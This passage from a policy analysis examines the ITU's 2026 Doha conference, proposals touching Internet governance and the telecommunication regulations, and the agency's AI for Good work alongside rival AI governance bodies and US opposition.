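The proposals are a better test of Kleinwächter's forecast, since they came from the member states he was worried about. Many reached the ITU late. The Internet Society gave 19 October as the deadline but said the conference could accept later ones. The accounts of submissions below come from two CircleID articles, *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* and *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

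| Resolution | Subject | Who proposed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | Role of governments in managing multilingual domain names | China |
| 140 | The ITU's part in following up the World Summit | African states; Asia-Pacific states |
| 146 | Review of the International Telecommunication Regulations | African states |
| 180 | Adoption of IPv6, the newer and much larger system of IP addresses | Arab states; Asia-Pacific states |

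This list partly confirms the forecast. Governments brought domain names and IP addresses back to the ITU, and two of the four resolutions that had worried ICANN in 2018 are in the table. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* adds that other proposals dealt with domain name system security, Internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks. The Internet Society opposed those that would have extended the ITU's remit into work that other institutions already do.

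However, an amendment is not necessarily an attempt to take control. China's proposal concerned domain names in scripts such as Chinese or Arabic, and governments have an interest in how their languages appear. CircleID noted that the public register of proposals did not show whether China wanted governments to have more or less responsibility for these names. The IPv6 proposals might have been only about technical help for countries that are slow to adopt the new addresses.

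These were also changes to ITU resolutions, which direct the ITU's own work and cannot oblige ICANN or a regional registry to do anything. The Internet Society expected no changes to the ITU's two basic treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. In 2003, by contrast, China proposed handing ICANN's functions to the ITU outright. If Doha continued Kleinwächter's "uphill battle", the governments fighting it had lowered their aims, at least for the moment.

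### Resolution 146 and the telecommunication treaty

Resolution 146 mattered most, because it could lead to binding rules. It governs the review of the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty over which the ITU's members split in Dubai in 2012. Many states that refused the 2012 version still apply the one from 1988, so two versions are in force.

According to CircleID, an expert group set up under the resolution had finished examining the treaty and its continuing relevance before the Doha conference opened. The member states had to decide what to do next. Some wanted to reopen negotiations and others to end the review. On 7 November, two days before the opening, a group of African states submitted an amendment on how the review should work.

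Much communication now runs over the Internet, and little over the telephone networks for which states first wrote the regulations. Both camps can argue from this fact. Governments that want common rules can conclude that the treaty needs updating, while those that think the market and the engineers have managed well can conclude that they no longer need a treaty.

The Internet Society's fear that a new conference would revive the quarrel of 2012 seems reasonable, because it would be hard to modernise a telecommunication treaty without asking whether it should cover Internet services. But reopening the treaty would fall well short of giving states control of the Internet, since a state that refused to join a new version would not have to follow it. The more likely damage is a third set of regulations and several more years of dispute.

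### What Doha adopted

Representatives of 179 of the ITU's 194 member states came to Doha, and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of what the conference agreed. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reported a consensus on priorities including AI, resilience, connectivity and space communications. The states agreed to cooperate on protecting submarine cables and other networks, to make Internet access more affordable and to improve communications for disaster response. They also adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026).

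None of these priorities involves taking over domain names or IP addresses. They suit Bogdan-Martin's programme well and are close to the harmless agenda Kleinwächter hoped for in 2023.

But the list comes from the ITU's announcement of its own success, and it leaves out the hardest questions. The ITU did not explain there how the states had settled the proposals on Internet governance or on Resolution 146. CircleID reported on 28 November that the ITU had posted the provisional Final Acts the day before but restricted access to authorised users. This was a poor way to end a conference that was supposed to show how well governments work with everyone else. The engineers and civil society groups most affected by the texts had to wait to read them, unless they had access through a delegation or a membership.

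The states probably did not decide to hold a new treaty conference, since that would need a date and a budget, and the organisers would have had little reason to leave it out of the announcement. Smaller changes would be much easier to miss, and any of them would give the next round a starting point. The states could have kept the treaty review going under new terms, given governments a larger role in multilingual domain names, or widened the tasks of the Internet working group without opening it to other stakeholders.

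Kleinwächter has not yet published an assessment of Doha. His latest CircleID post, dated 24 November 2026, is about autonomous weapons. On DENIC's *Internet Governance* page, his newest monthly report covers October, including the tenth anniversary of the end of US oversight of ICANN.

On the available evidence, his 2023 reading holds for the ITU's leadership, which has not visibly sought control of Internet names and addresses since Bogdan-Martin took office. But it was premature for the member states, some of which came to Doha with proposals to extend the ITU's remit to managing Internet identifiers.

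## AI for Good: who takes part, and what authority does the ITU have over AI?

No single organisation does for AI what ICANN does for domain names, so the ITU displaces nobody when it works on AI. For most of its life, the AI for Good programme met little of the suspicion the agency faces when IP addresses come up. Kleinwächter's doubts concern the programme's newest part, a commission of presidents and company heads that the ITU launched in July 2026. That autumn the United States raised a broader objection and asked the ITU's members to bar the agency from work on AI governance.

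### The ITU's case

The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, and more than 40 other UN agencies have since become partners in the programme. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), from the Secretary-General to the ITU Council, groups the agency's AI work under "Solutions and Knowledge, Skills and Capacity, Standards and Policy". The work includes a public repository of AI projects that serve the UN's development goals and a coalition of organisations that teach AI skills. The ITU also writes technical standards, and by mid-2025 it had published over 150 related to AI and was working on at least 100 more, according to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), a summary of that year's opening keynote.

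Its best argument is that countries with no AI industry of their own have few places where they can learn from others and be heard. According to the same keynote, 85% of ITU members have no AI policy, and only 32 countries have significant computing power. The OECD, to which many AI experts looked for guidance in 2022, has 38 members, most of them rich. The ITU has 194, and developing countries have used their votes there. Egypt led the adoption of a resolution directing the ITU's development sector to provide technical help and training, mainly to poorer states, as MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reported.

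Many governments need this help. But the number of published standards does not show whether any AI company uses them. The ITU also knows far more about networks than about the large models that governments now worry about.

### What the ITU's mandate allows

ITU's *International Telecommunication Union’s Contribution to the priority theme*, a paper for a UN science commission, describes the ITU's AI programme as "guided by" *Resolution 214*, which member states adopted at the Bucharest conference in 2022. The resolution is narrower than the programme's reputation suggests. Under it, the ITU should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and foster the networks that AI needs, "within its mandate and core competencies". The resolution instructs the Secretary-General to focus on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient.

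She is also to keep working with other UN agencies on using AI for sustainable development, "such as through the AI for Good platform". This clause is the summit's formal basis. The resolution does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics as tasks for the ITU, but it lists other organisations, including UNESCO and the OECD, that already work on AI principles and standards.

The ITU's work on AI is mostly holding meetings, and those who attend a summit have no obligation to act on it. Its technical standards are voluntary too, but they can matter more, because a government may write a standard into national law or buy only products that meet it. Binding international rules would need a treaty, and the ITU has none on AI. Like other ITU resolutions, Resolution 214 places no duty on outsiders such as AI developers.

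Pledges, which commit only those who sign them, have become a popular substitute for rules. On 16 November 2026 the ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched the Antalya AI Pledge with an initial coalition of governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups. The ITU (2026) announced that signatories commit to measurable steps towards running AI on low-emission power and sustainable infrastructure.

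The ITU is most likely to gain real influence over AI through standards. At the 2026 summit, it announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. The group will develop ways to give these agents a trusted digital identity and keep their behaviour accountable. Identifying machines on a network is ordinary work for a telecommunications agency, but deciding what counts as trustworthy behaviour is closer to the AI governance that Resolution 214 leaves to others. If a state later made such a standard compulsory, the ITU would have shaped AI regulation without adopting binding rules itself.

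### Kleinwächter on the Geneva week of July 2026

In July 2026 the AI for Good summit took place in Geneva in the same week as the ITU's WSIS Forum and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter puts the week's total attendance at 12,000 people from 177 countries, which doesn't show how many came for AI for Good. He mentions the summit only in brackets, in a paragraph about the WSIS Forum, and does not comment on the summit's speakers or results.

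He gives more space to the Global Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July, but again mostly describes it. Participants looked for common ground on AI testing, risks and standards, particularly standards that protect children. A central demand was that humans keep the final decision in critical areas such as law enforcement, health care and military uses of AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued for global rules and pointed out that aviation and medicine had earned public trust because their makers were held accountable. Other speakers discussed the concentration of AI development in a few hands and the role of the Global South.

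Kleinwächter also reports criticism that too many forums now discuss the same subject, and a call for a "dialogue of dialogues". He then reports that the ITU launched another forum.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU announced the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, a day after Axios reported the news in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is the permanent vice-chair. The Commission first met in Geneva on 8 July and has 44 founding members, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*.

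Kleinwächter presents the Commission as a follow-up to the Broadband Commission, which the ITU runs with UNESCO and has published a yearly report on connectivity since 2010. The members he lists include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and the heads of the World Trade Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. He also names executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Pfizer, Microsoft, Nvidia, Vodafone, ZTE, Alphabet and Qualcomm. He quotes the Commission's aim of bridging digital divides so that AI helps to solve global challenges without deepening inequalities.

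Kleinwächter then criticizes the Commission for including no representatives of civil society, even though it intends to argue for a multistakeholder approach to AI governance. He also writes that the Commission's relationship to the UN AI Panel, a group of 40 experts who report evidence on AI to governments, "remains unclear".

The ITU's own description of the members supports the first criticism. According to ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*, they are heads of state and government, company heads and other top executives, and heads of UN agencies. The description omits civil society and the engineers and academics whom multistakeholder bodies normally include.

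In its defence, the ITU could point to the launch announcement, which, as IT-Online reported, promised to connect leaders who build technology or shape policy with others who "represent communities". But it is hard to tell which members represent communities, and an elected president could claim to do so. The ITU could also point to the AI for Good Global Commission's website, which states that new members will join and widen the commission's "stakeholder perspectives". That would answer Kleinwächter if some of them came from civil society groups, but it is a weak defence of the present list because the new members are unnamed and have yet to join.

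The omission matters because, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, the members will examine how the concentration of computing power and data affects the development of AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out much of the world's computing power for AI, and Nvidia sells most of the chips. Their executives know the subject very well, but they would be judging their own companies' market position, and no digital rights or consumer organisation is on the commission to disagree with them. The presidents and ministers might disagree, but many of them want these companies to invest in their countries.

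The ITU has partly answered Kleinwächter's second criticism. In the same overview, it wrote that the Commission's work would "complement" the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue, but did not explain how. The Commission plans to draw on scientific research and international data. The ITU did not say whether that includes the Panel's reports, or whether the Commission will send its findings to the Global Dialogue.

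The three bodies could easily repeat each other's work. The Panel has already covered education, the economy, personal freedom and child protection, while the Commission will study workforce readiness and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement and learning. It would make sense for the Panel to establish the facts and for the Commission to find money and partners for projects. The AI for Good Global Commission hints at this role when it mentions "public-private commitments" to spread useful applications. Kagame made a similar point at the launch when he said, according to paulkagame.rw, "The objective isn't just to have a conversation." But the ITU has not limited the Commission to this task, and Kleinwächter was right to call the relationship unclear.

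The Commission also does not fit easily under Resolution 214, which is about telecommunications. Its members are to consider policy choices about how to balance fast innovation with transparency and accountability, which is AI governance. The ITU could cite a clause that asks the Secretary-General to look for "collaboration with relevant stakeholders", but the clause applies only "with regard to this resolution". The Commission has no binding powers, so few governments had a reason to object.

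### Other claimants to AI governance

Governments had given the UN AI Panel its task before the ITU set up the Commission. The Panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Kleinwächter compares it to the UN's climate panel, which assesses research so that governments can base decisions on it. In its first report, a 50-page document published on 1 July 2026, the Panel warned that evidence lags behind the technology and that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late" to act. The Panel has since tried to work faster. In September it published a short brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control over them, after an incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) described the brief as warning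 of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

China has founded a rival body outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its treaty in Shanghai, including Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Russia and Serbia. By the end of August it had 38 members, none of them Western. Kleinwächter calls it a "counterweight" in his heading and notes that its nine-page treaty gives no role to non-state representatives. He also reports that commentators see it as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance of 25 states.

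| Body | Who sits on it | Who decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Commission | Heads of state, ministers, company executives, heads of UN agencies | Its members, led by Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin, with no power over anyone else | Advice and voluntary commitments |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states and other stakeholders | Nobody; it is a place for discussion | Debate on the Panel's findings and on possible common rules |
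| UN AI Panel | 40 experts | The experts, on the content of their reports | Assessments of the evidence for governments |
| WAICO | 38 states at the end of August 2026 | Member states | Cooperation among members and help with AI infrastructure in the Global South |

WAICO is the only one of the four with its own treaty, and the only one Kleinwächter describes as open only to states. The Global Dialogue is open to many more kinds of participants, but they have no decisions to make. None of the four comes close to the "shared decision making" he hopes for in Internet governance. The Commission is perhaps the most frustrating case, since the ITU chose the members and could have invited anyone.

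WAICO is the more serious competitor for the ITU. The ITU's strongest claim is that it helps countries without an AI industry, and WAICO was founded to do much the same. China can offer these countries chips, data centres and models, while the ITU mostly offers training and standards. But the ITU has nearly universal membership, so countries can take part in its programmes without having to choose between the United States and China.

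Guterres made the same argument for the UN as a whole at the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing. President Xi Jinping warned there against AI monopolies and called for "a symphony of international cooperation". According to Kleinwächter, Guterres insisted in his speech that every nation needs to be included, and that the UN had already created a forum for this, the Global Dialogue.

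### The United States and Resolution 214

Kleinwächter reports in one sentence, without comment, that the US government rejects the Global Dialogue. President Trump went further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein reported. In the same speech he announced that AI would now officially be called "super intelligence", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). A day later the State Department ordered the diplomats who deal with international organisations to use the new term, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

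The US was already cool towards the UN on AI governance before Trump's second term. A UN advisory body had proposed a global AI fund with $10 billion in start-up money and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported that the US government disliked such plans.

The ITU's AI work was different because the United States helped to start it. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the engineer and lawyer Anthony Rutkowski traced Resolution 214 to 2022 proposals by the United States and Canada and, separately, by the Europeans. Two years later, the United States and its allies Australia and Canada drafted a further resolution on AI standards for telecommunications, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024).

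For the Doha conference of November 2026, the United States proposed rewriting the resolution it had helped to create. According to Rutkowski, the American draft replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Five other proposals came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski considered all five modest and, as his title suggests, wanted to keep the resolution.

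The same government backed Bogdan-Martin to lead the ITU. A government can want the ITU to write telecommunication standards, want one of its own citizens in charge, and still refuse the UN any say in how companies build AI. CEPA's *Why the next UN tech election matters* made a similar case before the conference, arguing that the election mattered partly because the delegates in Doha might also extend the ITU's remit to AI.

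Bogdan-Martin has widened the ITU's AI work, which is a problem for Washington. She is vice-chair of a Commission that will discuss transparency and accountability, and her report to the Council includes "policy" in its description of the agency's activities. The American ban would have applied to projects that the American Secretary-General runs, and executives from several of the largest American AI companies have joined one of them.

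CircleID reported that governments agreed in Doha to advance AI standards for security and interoperability and to build technical expertise in developing countries. Arete News described this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The ITU announced a consensus on "AI" in the headline listed in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026), so at least its press office had not adopted the American term.

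These decisions do not show what happened to the proposed ban, because it would still have allowed technical standards and training, and any change to Resolution 214 would appear in the restricted Final Acts. Since the conference worked by consensus, the United States probably could not have imposed a ban that nobody else had proposed, but it could have blocked language that gave the ITU a clear role in AI governance. The most likely result is therefore a resolution close to the 2022 version that adds work on standards and training but leaves the limits of the ITU's AI policy work unsettled.

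Kleinwächter has followed the shift in the US since the summer. DENIC's list of topics for his September report includes the Security Council's debate on AI and the US debate on "Super Intelligence". Its list for October includes an American "Super Intelligence Force". Neither list includes the ITU's AI programme.
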